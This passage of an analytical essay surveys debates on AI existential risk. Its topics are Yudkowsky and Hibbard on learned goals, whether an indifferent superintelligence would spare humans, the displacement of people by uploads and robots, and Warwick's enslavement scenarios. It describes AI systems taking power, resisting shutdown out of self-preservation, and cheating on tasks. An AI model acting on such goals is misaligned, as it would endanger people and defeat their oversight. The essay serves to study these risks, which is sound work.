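This was much more pessimistic than his position in 2001, when he had expected small mistakes in the laboratory to give warning. The two positions differ partly because they concern different kinds of error. A machine that misjudges the consequences of its actions will make visible blunders while it is young and fewer as it learns, but one with a slightly wrong goal may make none until it has the power to pursue that goal in ways its makers never tested.

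### Hibbard's answer

Hibbard objected within days, and he and Yudkowsky argued through June 2006. Hibbard complained that he had never proposed using a network like the Army's, and that he had since improved his design. His main charge, published online in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), was that Yudkowsky's example assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He called these "obvious contradictory assumptions" that showed a preference for drama over reason.

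Yudkowsky answered that the machine could easily tell the two apart, since even a simple program can detect that two pictures differ. The difficulty lies in which pictures the machine counts as examples of its goal, and the pictures themselves do not determine that.

Even for tiny pictures, the trainers' labels leave many possible sortings open. A black-and-white picture of three pixels by three can take 2⁹, or 512, forms, and there are 2⁵¹² ways to sort those forms into "smile" and "not a smile". If the trainers label a hundred forms, the other 412 can still be sorted in 2⁴¹² ways, or about 10¹²⁴, all consistent with the labels. The machine's method of generalising determines which of these it adopts. A more powerful machine with the same method and the same labels may only reach the same wrong sorting faster.

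Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was judging stupidity by the wrong standard. Mistaking clouds for tanks looks foolish only to someone who knows that the programmers wanted the AI to detect tanks. An AI is its code, not a separate reader of the code who can reject it if the result seems silly. He said he had made a similar mistake himself for some years.

The design Hibbard had published in 2004 used two separate sets of learning processes. One learned to recognise people and their happiness, was rewarded when people agreed with it, and kept learning as the world changed. The other learned how to act and was rewarded for the happiness that the first recognised. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference from the first proposal. He suggested that such a machine might count tiny loudspeakers chirping their approval as people who agreed with it. Hibbard's best reply was that people agree very widely about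 what counts as a human being, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them will learn to classify as they do.

Hibbard was wrong about the contradiction, because a superintelligence could understand exactly what its makers meant and still act on something else, as a person can understand a religion without following it. But Yudkowsky showed only that a bad generalisation is possible. Learning systems don't choose at random among the 10¹²⁴ sortings, and since 2006 they have learned human categories remarkably well. Any leading AI model of 2026 can explain why a microscopic smiley face is not a happy person. This supports Hibbard's view that AI can learn human concepts, but it doesn't show that a system which understands a human concept will also take it as its goal.

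Both men eventually stopped defending their first proposals. Hibbard said he would step in if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. Yudkowsky could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he still considered correct, apart from one piece of standard mathematics, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

### Malice, kindness and intelligence

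*Creating Friendly AI* argued that people were projecting human psychology onto AI when they expected it to hate its makers or rebel like a slave, an expectation they had picked up from films. People resent orders, hold grudges and seek power for themselves because these traits helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. An AI has no such ancestors, and will have these traits only if something in its construction produces them.

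People often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if an AI that was curious for friendly reasons came to find curiosity more interesting than friendliness. The worry makes sense for a human, who gets a small thrill from solving a puzzle and may come to live for it. An AI that rates its actions only by how well they serve its supergoal would not get that thrill. Bostrom made the same point about rebellion. People are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its supergoal and feel no wish to be free.

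This argument makes many film plots implausible, but it also makes the danger harder to see, because a machine without hatred would show none as a warning. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", Yudkowsky wrote in the 2008 chapter, adding that people are made of atoms it could use for something else. The argument rules out inborn kindness as firmly as inborn malice. It is weaker for today's AI models than for the machines Yudkowsky had in mind, because today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Although they did not evolve human motives through natural selection, they could acquire them by imitating that writing, which includes both kindness and revenge.

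Some people hoped that morality would come with intelligence. They reasoned that if some things really are right and others wrong, a mind far better than ours should discover which, and a mind that knows what is right will do it. Yudkowsky recalled in blog posts from 2008 that in the late 1990s he too had thought any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. Given that belief, his early declaration that he put the singularity before humanity made sense, because hastening the singularity would also be the best thing anyone could do for morality.

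By 2001 he treated friendliness as something people had to design. He kept some of the old hope. *Creating Friendly AI* describes an ideal machine that does the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that is. But a machine could do that only if its makers had built it to care about getting the answer right.

Bostrom's 2003 paper separates the two halves of the hopeful argument, moral knowledge and moral motivation. To the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, he wrote, a superintelligence would be better at it than we are, but its designers would choose its original motives. A superintelligence built to make paperclips could write an excellent book on ethics if doing so led to more paperclips. Anyone who rejects this must hold that nobody can fully understand a moral truth without wanting to act on it, a view some philosophers hold. Even they have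 to explain how that desire would override every other goal the machine has. They must also be right that moral truths exist and favour human survival.

### What it would cost to spare people

If the machine is indifferent, it might leave us alone. It would lose very little by doing so. The roughly six billion people alive in 2001 weigh 3.6 × 10¹¹ kilograms at 60 kilograms each. The Earth weighs 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so their bodies make up about 6 parts in 100 trillion of it. A paperclip maker that used everything except those bodies would still make 99.999999999994% of the possible paperclips.

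People need more than their own atoms. But a machine with a solar system at its disposal could leave them the entire Earth and its sunlight by giving up only about 0.2% of the matter in the sun's planets and less than one two-billionth of the sun's output.

But however little a machine would lose by sparing people, it has no reason to spare them unless its goal gives their survival some value. Let *c* be what the machine loses by sparing people and *w* be the value its goal places on their survival. It spares them if *w* is greater than *c*. When *c* is 6 parts in 100 trillion, almost any *w* above zero is enough. Unless people are useful to the paperclip maker, its *w* is zero, so it does not spare them.

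Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, explained this in a blog post, *But why would the AI kill us?* He pointed out that the living world is full of usable energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another, and that an indifferent machine has the same reason to use it. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* add that almost every problem has a more efficient solution than humans, so a machine would have little use for them as workers or trading partners.

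Other writers have asked whether *w* would really be zero. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought it quite plausible that an AI would be at least slightly kind, as people are to animals. People kill cows for some gain, but not for arbitrarily trivial reasons, and he estimated that humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of any weak creatures that exist. For a machine that spreads through the galaxy, much less than a millionth could be enough. A trillionth of the mass of a hundred billion stars like the sun is a tenth of the sun's mass, or about 33,000 times the mass of the Earth.

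Soares agreed that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that an AI would do it in precisely the right way. Respect for the preferences of existing weak creatures can mean many things, and he expected that most versions a machine might acquire would not lead anywhere people would like. A slight concern can also lose to a slightly stronger one, just as someone who cares a little about a flower may still pave it over because he cares a little more about parking. And a machine that cares about happy minds in general, but not about the ones that already exist, might replace us with better ones.

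Christiano worried mainly that even an AI that cared a little about people could kill most of them in a struggle for control, or fail to reach an agreement that would have kept them alive. This is a serious gap in the argument that an AI would spare people because it would lose so little by doing so. The figure of 6 parts in 100 trillion applies only once the AI has won. Before then, people can switch it off or build a rival, so it could lose everything by leaving them alone.

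A little concern would therefore help most if the machine took power without a fight and cared about people as they are. According to the book's companion pages, even that much concern is unlikely. Nobody has measured how likely it is, and it depends on how training shapes an AI's motives, which Yudkowsky could only speculate about in 2001.

### The argument since 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would cause human extinction, but it gives a different account of how the AI gets that goal. In the early examples, a programmer writes the goal down. Developers of modern AI models instead adjust billions of numbers until the model behaves as they want, and they do not know in any detail what goals it has acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to be a complicated mix of strange drives that happened to produce good behaviour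 during training. They compare this to evolution, in which natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet produced many people who use contraception.

Soares described the same outcome as older accounts when he told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to take a job at Anthropic, questioned the first step of this argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He was not sure that AI motives would turn out so alien, since developers start by training a model on a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives it many human-like ways of representing the world. This is the most direct challenge to the wrong-goal argument, because it concerns how people build these systems. But a model could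 have a human-like concept of something without having it as a goal.

*AI Ethics: If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die?*, from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, makes a different complaint, that the many contingencies in the book's case "deeply handicap" its authors. The reviewers considered themselves qualified to assess only the book's claims about how people ignore disasters in the making, but their point about contingencies has some force. If each of the four steps had an independent 80% chance of being right, the whole chain would have a 41% chance, which is far below the certainty in the book's title but still not reassuring.

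If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis on computers people had allotted to it, its success would show that a proof does not require a planet's worth of hardware and that an AI can treat the problem as a limited task. The argument would still be unsettled, because this would not test what a superintelligence would do if the proof were its only supergoal and it had the means to seize whatever it could use.

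Cheating is more directly relevant to the mismatch between what people want and what a system pursues. An AI agent that cheats on a task appears to succeed without producing the result its user wanted, which is a small example of a proxy replacing the real aim. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected small, harmless failures well before a catastrophic one, and cheating that people catch in a test would be a failure of that kind.

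Even an agent that cheated in only one run out of a hundred would cheat 10,000 times in a million runs. But an agent can cheat on a task without having a lasting goal of its own, let alone one that would be worth seizing power for. And a model that rarely cheats in tests could still have a wrong goal that it has no chance to pursue there, which was Yudkowsky's concern in 2006.

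## Displacement by competition: people priced out, and values lost

Several people in the debate thought humanity could lose as much through ordinary competition as it would to a paperclip maker that kills people because its designers gave it the wrong goal. If machines, or human minds copied into machines, can do more than people with the same money or matter, they will end up with most of both. People may then be unable to afford to live. And if competition rewards only hard work and fast copying, the winners may have given up everything people now value.

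### The marsupials of South America

Moravec's book *Robot* contains the best-known version of the idea, in a passage that Joy tried out on his friends. Moravec wrote that ten million years ago, sea separated North and South America, and South America was populated by marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals came south. They had slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems, and within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the marsupials.

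Moravec thought that in a completely free market, superior robots would affect people in the same way. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, and would push their prices beyond human reach. Biological humans, unable to pay for food and shelter, would be "squeezed out of existence". This could happen without the robots attacking anyone or even wanting people gone.

The comparison leaves out the fact that people, unlike the marsupials, would start out owning all the land, mines and robots. A farmer who sold a field to a robot company would become rich rather than go hungry. This kind of competition ruins people who have only their labour to sell or who cannot hold on to what they own.

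### Wages in a world of copies

Hanson had already worked out what might happen to labour in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He supposed that designing an artificial mind from scratch would prove extremely hard, and that engineers would learn to make uploads first, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding it. KurzweilAI.net republished the paper in June 2001.

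A copy of an upload needs no childhood or training. Hanson imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, perhaps as a loan that the copy will repay out of her earnings. The lawyer agrees if the copy's life would be worth living on what remains. She has the same reason to agree again as long as wages stay above that level, so wages keep falling until they reach the lowest amount that some competent upload will accept. Most uploads may refuse to copy themselves, but a few willing ones are enough to push wages down this far. A large share of contract lawyers might then be copies of the same woman.

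A December 1999 message to the Extropians list explained the process by comparing how fast populations and economies can double. For thousands of years the economy doubled about every 900 years. People could have children much faster than that, so most of them lived near subsistence. In recent centuries the economy has doubled about every fifteen years, faster than people can raise and train children, and incomes have risen. Uploads could copy themselves faster than the economy grew, even if it doubled every year. If they doubled every month, one upload would become 4,096 after a year. Together they would have twice the wealth the first had started with, so each would have about a two-thousandth as much. In practice, copying would stop sooner, when wages fell to the cost of running a copy.

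That cost might be very low. Using Drexler's designs, Hanson described an upload seven millimetres tall that moves and thinks about 260 times as fast as a person and consumes 16 watts. A human body uses about 100 watts, so the upload would need roughly 1/1,600 as much energy per hour of experience.

Suppose that a machine can do a job for 1,000 dollars a year, that employers can get as many such machines as they want, and that a person needs 5,000 dollars a year to live. No employer will pay a person more than 1,000 dollars a year for that job. Comparative advantage guarantees even the least productive worker some work, as economists sometimes point out, because there is always a task at which he is least far behind, but it doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on. If every job is like this one, someone without savings is 4,000 dollars short each year and cannot survive without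 help, while someone with 100,000 dollars invested at 5 percent receives 5,000 dollars a year and can survive without working.

She is safe only while the price of necessities stays where it is, and Moravec expected robot industries to push it up. Let *W* be her wealth, *r* the yearly return on it, *C* what she needs this year and *g* the yearly rise in that cost. She can live on her capital indefinitely only if

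*W* × (*r* − *g*) ≥ *C*

If her cost of living rises by 3 percent a year, she needs 250,000 dollars. With 100,000, she runs out of money in the twenty-seventh year. A higher return would help her, and Hanson expected interest rates to rise if faster uploads made wealth grow faster. With a 20 percent return and steady prices, 25,000 dollars would be enough.

Hanson did not regard falling wages as a disaster, because he expected total wealth to rise. Someone who owned a mixture of land, company shares and loans to uploads would gain more from these than she lost in wages, and could "stop working, yet get richer and richer". He advised his readers to spread their assets while they still could, for example by trading a fraction of their future wages for shares. This is good advice for people who have something to invest, but Hanson also assumed that before uploading most wealth would consist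 of people's ability to work, which would lose its value.

A later post on Econlib, an economics site, drew the distinction more clearly after a conversation with Hanson. Wages for both humans and robots would fall to subsistence, but human consumption could stay well above it because people would have other sources of income. The machines, far more numerous, would earn only their upkeep. Predicting how people would fare, including whether they would starve, therefore requires knowing who owns the machines as well as what happens to wages.

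Wages might also rise before they fall. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson modelled machines that complement human labour at some jobs and replace it at others. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and people who work alongside them become more productive. An architect with drafting software, for example, can design more buildings and earn more. As computers take over most jobs, the effect of replacement can outweigh these gains, and wages drop. If the model is right, decades of rising wages would be poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

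Economists still disagree about this. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that artificial general intelligence could be an exception to the usual optimistic view that automation creates at least as many opportunities as it destroys. Earlier technologies automated particular tasks, so displaced workers could move to others. Epoch AI defines artificial general intelligence as a technology that can substitute for people in all tasks, including physical ones and any invented later, so displaced workers would have no other tasks to move to.

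This argument depends heavily on the definition. If some customers will always pay extra for a human nurse, priest or violinist, then machines cannot substitute for people in everything, and some human wages could stay high. Whether such work could support everybody depends on how much of their income the owners of machines want to spend on it.

### A retirement paid for by robots

Moravec's answer, in a 1995 *Wired* interview with Charles Platt, was to tax corporations and pay everyone a lifelong pension. He said that fully automated industry would create enough wealth for retirement to begin at birth. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he said that as automation pushed people out of the job market, the social security system would retire them in progressively younger age brackets until it reached newborns. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) reported that this long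 and idyllic retirement could come as early as 2050.

If a hundred of the 1,000-dollar machines are at work for each person, a yearly tax of 50 dollars on each machine raises the 5,000 dollars that the person needs. The machine would then cost 1,050 dollars a year, still far less than a human worker, so its owner would keep using it.

Hanson also thought governments would do better to tax uploads and their copies than to ban them. A ban in one country would only delay uploading until another country allowed it, and computers would become cheaper in the meantime. The delay would increase inequality, because the first few dozen uploads might then fill nearly every job with billions of copies before anyone else could join in.

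He acknowledged in a footnote that, counted per copy, such a tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. A contributor to the Extropians list who signed himself Hal pursued this point in July 2000. He wrote that each upload might sensibly make a copy or two, and that they could all end up worse off as a result, while people who had never uploaded lived on the proceeds. He asked whether copying would still make everyone rich if the copies had an equal say and an equal claim to the money. In the example above it would not, because the 5,000 dollars that keeps one person alive would come to about 50 dollars each if she shared it with the hundred machines. The comfortable retirement therefore depends on the workers being either machines that are owed nothing or minds whose interests are ignored.

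It also depends on the machines continuing to pay. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), Moravec proposed using humanity's position as founder to make the machines "tame", so that their most basic motivation was to support people, like dutiful children caring for ageing parents. But he also said that competition between individuals, companies and countries virtually ensures that machines will evolve as fast as they reasonably can. These claims are in tension, because a robot company that supports no pensioners can undercut one that does, and a country that levies no tax can attract such companies. In the passage that Joy quoted, Moravec said only that government could support people in this way "perhaps for a long while".

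Hanson considered whether uploads might refuse to repay their loans and seize everything by force. He compared this to short people rising up one night and killing all the tall ones. They could, but they don't, because someone might come for the blond people next week and because some of their best friends are tall. He concluded that the best way to keep the peace was to let uploads live, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else, and he thought especially heavy taxes on them might be a serious mistake. If so, the tax meant to keep people alive must stay low enough not to provoke the uploads who pay it. The comparison may also fail, because short people need tall people as colleagues and customers, while machines that do all the work may not need people for anything. Whether people would still control the governments that collect the tax is a separate question of subjugation.

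### Bostrom's evolutionary argument

In the scenarios so far, biological people lose out. In the main whimper on his 2002 list, Bostrom described how the uploads and machines themselves could lose what makes their lives worth having, even if every human had successfully become one of them. He laid out his reasoning in eleven steps in an appendix, which he called a "suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments" rather than a proof.

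He began by questioning the belief that evolution leads to higher things. It did lead from simple replicators to human beings, but any creature able to ask where evolution leads must live on a planet where it produced intelligent life, so this one case is weak evidence about what evolution usually does. People do not notice themselves evolving because a human generation takes at least fifteen years. Uploads and machine minds could reproduce almost instantly wherever there were resources. They could also foresee which traits were about to fail and change themselves in advance, so evolution would be far faster.

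The fifth step contains the central claim, that the activities people value may not be the ones that pay best in a posthuman economy. Beings who spend some of their resources on unproductive pursuits, whom Bostrom called "hobbyists", would be at a disadvantage against beings who spend everything on work and growth. One objection is that play, music and friendship must be useful, because evolution produced them. Bostrom agreed that play presumably evolved because it was useful to our ancestors, but nothing guarantees that what is useful in a different environment will also be something we value.

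Hanson expected selection to favour uploads whose values bring the greatest long-term financial return to their line of copies. They would give up "frills" that did not pay for themselves. Children would be a poor investment, because copying a trained adult costs much less than raising a child. Uploads would also come to accept deaths that most people now would refuse. A copy that gambled, lost its money and faced eviction from its brain might consider this no worse than forgetting a party where it had been drunk. Investors would speed up this selection by lending to the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values.

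Hanson did not find this especially sad, because he expected most uploads to value their lives even when those lives were hard or short. The facts about wages and copying don't settle whether a world of billions of uploads is good. Someone who accepts the uploads' own judgement may conclude that it is, while someone who cares about leisure or childhood may see it as a great loss.

The outcome is much worse if the winners feel nothing. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the most adaptive activities of the future may not involve consciousness. His longer paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), described how this might happen. Uploads could find it more efficient to outsource parts of their thinking to standard modules, first arithmetic, then planning, until nothing remained of the person except specialised programs trading with one another. Such a society could be richer and more complex than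 ours but contain no conscious beings. In the paper's other main scenario, the minds survive intact but do nothing except work, because enjoyment no longer gives them a competitive advantage.

If consciousness comes automatically with any sufficiently intelligent process, competition cannot remove it without also removing the intelligence. If it is an extra that uses up resources, or a by-product of the particular way brains work, competition might well remove it. Nobody knows which is true. A society of unconscious programs descended from uploads might still use all the words people use for feelings.

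### Shrinking shares and shrinking amounts

The sixth step of Bostrom's argument distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". A group may own a shrinking share of everything while its possessions stay the same or grow, or its possessions may also shrink until it dies out.

Suppose two groups, workers and hobbyists, start with equal wealth. The workers' wealth grows by 10 percent a year, while the hobbyists' grows by 9 percent because they spend the difference on leisure.

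| Years | Workers' wealth (start = 1) | Hobbyists' wealth (start = 1) | Hobbyists' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 13,781 | 5,529 | 29% |
| 500 | about 5 × 10²⁰ | about 5 × 10¹⁸ | 1% |

After a century, the hobbyists' relative position has fallen considerably, but they are more than 5,000 times richer than when they began. If they care about their music and their friends rather than their rank, they seem to have little to complain about.

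The growth in the table cannot continue forever, because matter and energy are limited. Once the total stops growing, a falling share means a falling amount. If the two groups divided a fixed amount of land and the hobbyists' share fell from 50 to 29 percent, the hobbyists would lose more than two fifths of their land.

A family that owns a farm and lives on what it produces can stay there indefinitely, however rich its neighbours are, provided that it never has to sell and the neighbours respect the boundary. Bostrom therefore made the hobbyists' fate depend on property rights. With nearly perfect enforcement, they would lose only in relative terms. He thought even this might count as a whimper if beings of no value came to own almost everything, because the lost potential would be so large. Without such enforcement, he expected the hobbyists to die out, because they would compete less efficiently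 for the same resources.

But someone has to enforce property rights. After a century the workers in the table are about two and a half times as rich as the hobbyists, and after five centuries nearly a hundred times. By then the hobbyists could not defend their property themselves and would depend on a police force or a court that the workers could outspend, or on the workers' restraint. Likewise, the woman with 100,000 dollars can live on her investments only as long as machines far richer than she is continue to recognise her claim to them.

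### Burning the cosmic commons

Property rights would be especially hard to enforce in space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled colonists who send out "seeds". Each seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, grows a colony there and launches more seeds. An unclaimed oasis belongs to whoever gets there first, since it is hard to see who could police settlers travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

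In a simplified form of the model, the average number of seeds that a colony successfully delivers to the next region is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the resources the colony has available for launching, *C* the cost of one seed, and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. A line of colonists can remain at the leading edge only if *G* is at least one. Selection then favours whichever strategy reaches the highest average speed while meeting that condition. Hanson found that *G* is exactly one at the edge, so that of all the seeds an oasis launches, an average of one succeeds.

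Suppose a colony has a million units of resources, each seed takes a thousand to make, and one seed in a thousand survives, so *G* is one. A line that sets aside 1 percent of its resources for music has a *G* of 0.99. If it tries to keep up with the front, 37 percent of its original numbers will remain there after a hundred generations, and practically none after a thousand. It could avoid this decline by travelling more slowly, but it would then fall behind and reach the good oases after others had taken them.

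After enough generations, the colonists at the front would care about almost nothing except staying there. Those who fell behind would inherit the same preferences, so they would hurry after the others instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He mainly wanted to explain why astronomers see so many unused resources and no aliens. Under his model, such a wave could have passed through our region long ago and missed us, but the model also predicts burnt-out oases, crashed seeds and a wall of activity somewhere far away.

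The result needs many generations. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists travel in short steps, which gives selection many chances to act. In the paper's model, settlers travel very long distances in a few generations, so competition within the species might lead to different strategies. With the figures above, a lineage that spends 1 percent on music would still have 95 percent of its original numbers after five generations.

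Colonists who want a galaxy full of happy lives could also avoid being outcompeted by postponing enjoyment. They have good reason to expand as fast as anyone else at first, since they can use every star they reach early for happy lives later. The hobbyists in the table could do the same. If they worked as hard as the others for a century, they would have 13,781 times their original wealth to spend on leisure instead of 5,529 times. This weakens the argument considerably, because valuing happiness need not slow anyone down. But the strategy works only if the race ends at some point, the winners can keep what they have, and people who postpone enjoyment for thousands of generations still want it at the end.

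### The singleton

Bostrom thought the only way to save the hobbyists might be to change what competition rewards. A government could tax the workers and give the money to the hobbyists. In the two-group example, a yearly transfer of half a percent of the workers' wealth would let both groups grow at 9.5 percent, and the hobbyists would keep their half. He called this directed evolution. Moravec's pension is the same remedy, but it would protect retired humans rather than music and friendship.

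This policy has the same weakness. A society that subsidises its hobbyists loses to one that puts everything into growth. A third group that grows at 10 percent, outside the tax, would be 58 percent richer after a century than either group inside it. The policy therefore has to cover everyone, and Bostrom concluded that this may require a singleton, with a single decision-maker at the top.

Bostrom wrote that a singleton could contain a very diverse collection of groups and individuals, and that it could be a democratic world government. It only has to be strong enough to prevent the kinds of competition that would destroy what people value. He left open whether one would form. He thought the question had some urgency, even though the whimper itself might take a very long time, because the evolutionary process or a race into space could be difficult or impossible to stop once it had begun.

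Hanson (2008) later made a similar point about the settlement of space, arguing that what our descendants do there depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but at larger scales living things have mostly competed.

A singleton strong enough to protect hobbyists for ever could also oppress them for ever, with no rival to stop it. The argument for a singleton therefore depends on showing that unrestrained competition would be worse, and the case for that is not overwhelming. Bostrom's conclusion holds only if no singleton forms and the future does not happen to reward the things people value. If friendship helps minds to cooperate, or curiosity helps them to invent, competition may preserve some of both. It probably wouldn't preserve everything people value, and nobody can say in advance how much would be left.

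### Heirs and merged humans

Moravec did not think the disappearance of biological humans would be a tragedy. He wrote in *The Age of Robots* (1993) that humanity would either have produced a worthy successor or have turned itself into something quite new, depending on one's point of view. In 1998, an interviewer for Robot Books asked him whether humanity would have failed if the world went on and nobody was there to see it. He replied that failure implies some external standard of success. By his own standard, producing artificial offspring that far surpass us would be "the grandest success possible", and stagnating within our present limits would be the tragic failure.

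He also regarded the machines as literal descendants. He said human thought would deliberately shape the robots, whereas ordinary children come from chemical processes much like those that make bacteria. DNA would no longer carry information from one generation to the next, but he compared this to the change from vinyl records to compact discs and said "it is the tune that matters, not the platter." The first generations of robots would start with our values, skills and dreams.

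If Moravec is right that the tune matters, it also matters whether the tune survives. His machines begin with human values but then spend many generations in competition that he considered relentless. According to Bostrom and Hanson, such competition eliminates any value that does not help its holder compete. Even if the first robots love music as much as we do, robots a thousand generations later might not. Parents can accept that their grandchildren will be different from them and still hope that they will enjoy something. So Moravec's defence works only if competition is less relentless than he thought, or if somebody restrains it.

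His defence also does little for the people who are alive during the succession. A woman who can no longer pay for food is not much better off because the robots that outbid her are humanity's heirs. Moravec's pension was meant to ensure that nobody had to face this. It could make the succession resemble a long old age for humanity, which would otherwise face famine as the machines took over.

Kurzweil hoped that people would become the machines themselves and so would not need heirs. As Joy described the idea, people would gradually replace themselves with robotic technology and achieve near immortality. Joy asked his friend Danny Hillis, a co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, what he thought. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He had told Kurzweil that he was as fond of his body as anyone, but that he would take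 a silicon body if he could live to 200 with it.

Joy doubted that people who downloaded themselves into their technology would still be themselves, or even human. He expected that life as a robot would probably have nothing recognisably human about it. He also rejected the idea that the robots would be our children, and wrote that "on this path our humanity may well be lost". His doubts came partly from decades of trying to make software reliable. He believed that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things.

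Joy offered little argument that a copied mind would be inhuman from the start. If the copy is accurate, the upload remembers its childhood, loves the same people and would be indignant to hear that it was not human. Hillis's answer deals fairly well with this form of the worry. It deals less well with the slower change Hanson described, in which every upload begins as a recognisable person, but those who don't miss childhood or leisure make most of the copies. People can get used to gradual change, but it can also take them far from anything they would have agreed to at the beginning. A merged human who keeps a slow biological brain for sentimental reasons would be a hobbyist in Bostrom's sense.

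Some people who build AI still hope to become the machines. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a dinner party in Silicon Valley, where the host told AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. He said they were lucky because they could simply upload their consciousness instead. By Hanson's reasoning, the guests would still have to compete after uploading, and their prospects would depend on what they owned when they uploaded and on how many copies of other people were willing to do their jobs for less.

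## Subjugation by machines or by the people who own them

Under subjugation people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have no power over their own future. Moravec's robots, by contrast, drive people to extinction through economic competition, without giving anyone an order. Writers around 2000 described three ways subjugation could happen. Machines might enslave people, people might depend on machines they no longer dared to switch off, or a few people might rule everyone else through machines that obeyed them. By Bostrom's definition, each of these is an existential disaster only if it is permanent, so it matters what could end it.

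### Warwick's labour camps

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, described enslavement in the most detail. His book *March of the Machines* came out in Britain on 6 March 1997. The next day, in the article *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) wrote that humans rule other animals only because they are more intelligent, and that machines would soon overtake humans. He said people should then be ready for "a life of slavery, with human farms and maybe even human pets".

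In October 1999 Yudkowsky remarked on the Extropians list that he would not fear the outcome if all humanity faced superhuman intelligence with Warwick's enthusiasm. Jim Fehlinger replied with long extracts from the second chapter of a 1998 edition of the book. The chapter describes the year 2050, when machines keep humans as labourers for work on rough ground and in awkward spaces. The machines castrate them and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. Labourers start at twelve, work almost sixteen hours a day, and sleep in camps with barely enough heat to keep them alive. Most are worn out by 27 or 28, and the machines send them to an incinerator. A few wild humans hide underground from periodic gassings.

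Andrew (1999) reviewed that edition under the book's title, *In the Mind of the Machine*, and described the chapter as a "worst-case" scenario. He added that Warwick imagined machines hunting humans for sport and staging gladiatorial combats. Warwick was less guarded in his newspaper article, where he wrote that people must expect slavery once machines reach human level.

People have since used the comparison with animals to describe different futures. Warwick compared people to animals owned by machines. Elon Musk still says that people will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence, as Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. The "domestic animals" in the passage that Joy quoted live under a human elite rather than machines.

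Warwick's account of how machines would take control depended on war. In his scenario, a country gives an intelligent network command of its missiles and pilotless aircraft so that the network can respond to an attack without waiting for a human. The network may then decide to fire before the enemy does, especially if the enemy has a similar network. Neither country can switch off its network without leaving itself defenceless.

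People could plausibly lose control of a war this way, but that does not explain why the winning machine would want labourers. Warwick expected some machines to acquire a goal of self-preservation from their designers or by evolution. Such a machine would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, but no obvious reason to run a labour camp. Andrew pointed out that Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes it true by definition that more intelligent machines will dominate people. Warwick also attributed human motives to machines rather freely, writing in the book that Deep Blue had let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing him in the first game who was the better player.

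Hal Finney replied to Fehlinger's extracts the same day. He asked why Warwick had made machines the villains, when the villains in every real case of camps and forced labour had been people. A human dictatorship could treat its victims the same way, and people who owned intelligent machines could treat the machines that way too, destroying them once they wore out. Finney called the scenario racist, which seems an odd charge because the machines did not exist. But he was right that Warwick's machines behave like the worst human masters, though nothing in their construction explains it. Their cruelty is an example of the human psychology that Yudkowsky thought people were projecting onto AI.

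Warwick's remedy was for humans to join the machines. In August 1998 he had a glass capsule of electronics under the skin of his arm for nine days, and doors opened and lights came on as he walked around his building. In Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), he said that computers would match human brains in twenty to thirty years, and that connecting the two might save the world. By his next book, according to Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000), he considered becoming cyborgs the only hope. But the implant was no evidence that a brain linked to a computer could keep pace with a superintelligence, since the biological half would still run at the speed of neurons. Warwick also said that someone linked to a computer in this way becomes something different, with different values, so the remedy might change the people it was supposed to save.

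### Why enslavement would probably not last

Salon opened its article on Warwick with *The Matrix*, a film in which computers keep people as living batteries. This could not work, because a body gives off no more energy than its food contains, and the machines could burn the food instead. Labour is a better reason to keep people, but only until the machines can build something that does the work with fewer resources.

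Warwick's labourers are inefficient even by his own figures. Someone who starts work at twelve and dies at 27 and a half lives for about 241,000 hours and works for about 91,000 of them. The machines therefore have to feed and warm a labourer for more than two and a half hours for each hour of work, and each new worker takes twelve years to raise. The manufacturing system that Yudkowsky took from Drexler's designs was supposed to copy itself in under an hour. A superintelligence with anything like it could build small robots to work in the awkward spaces.

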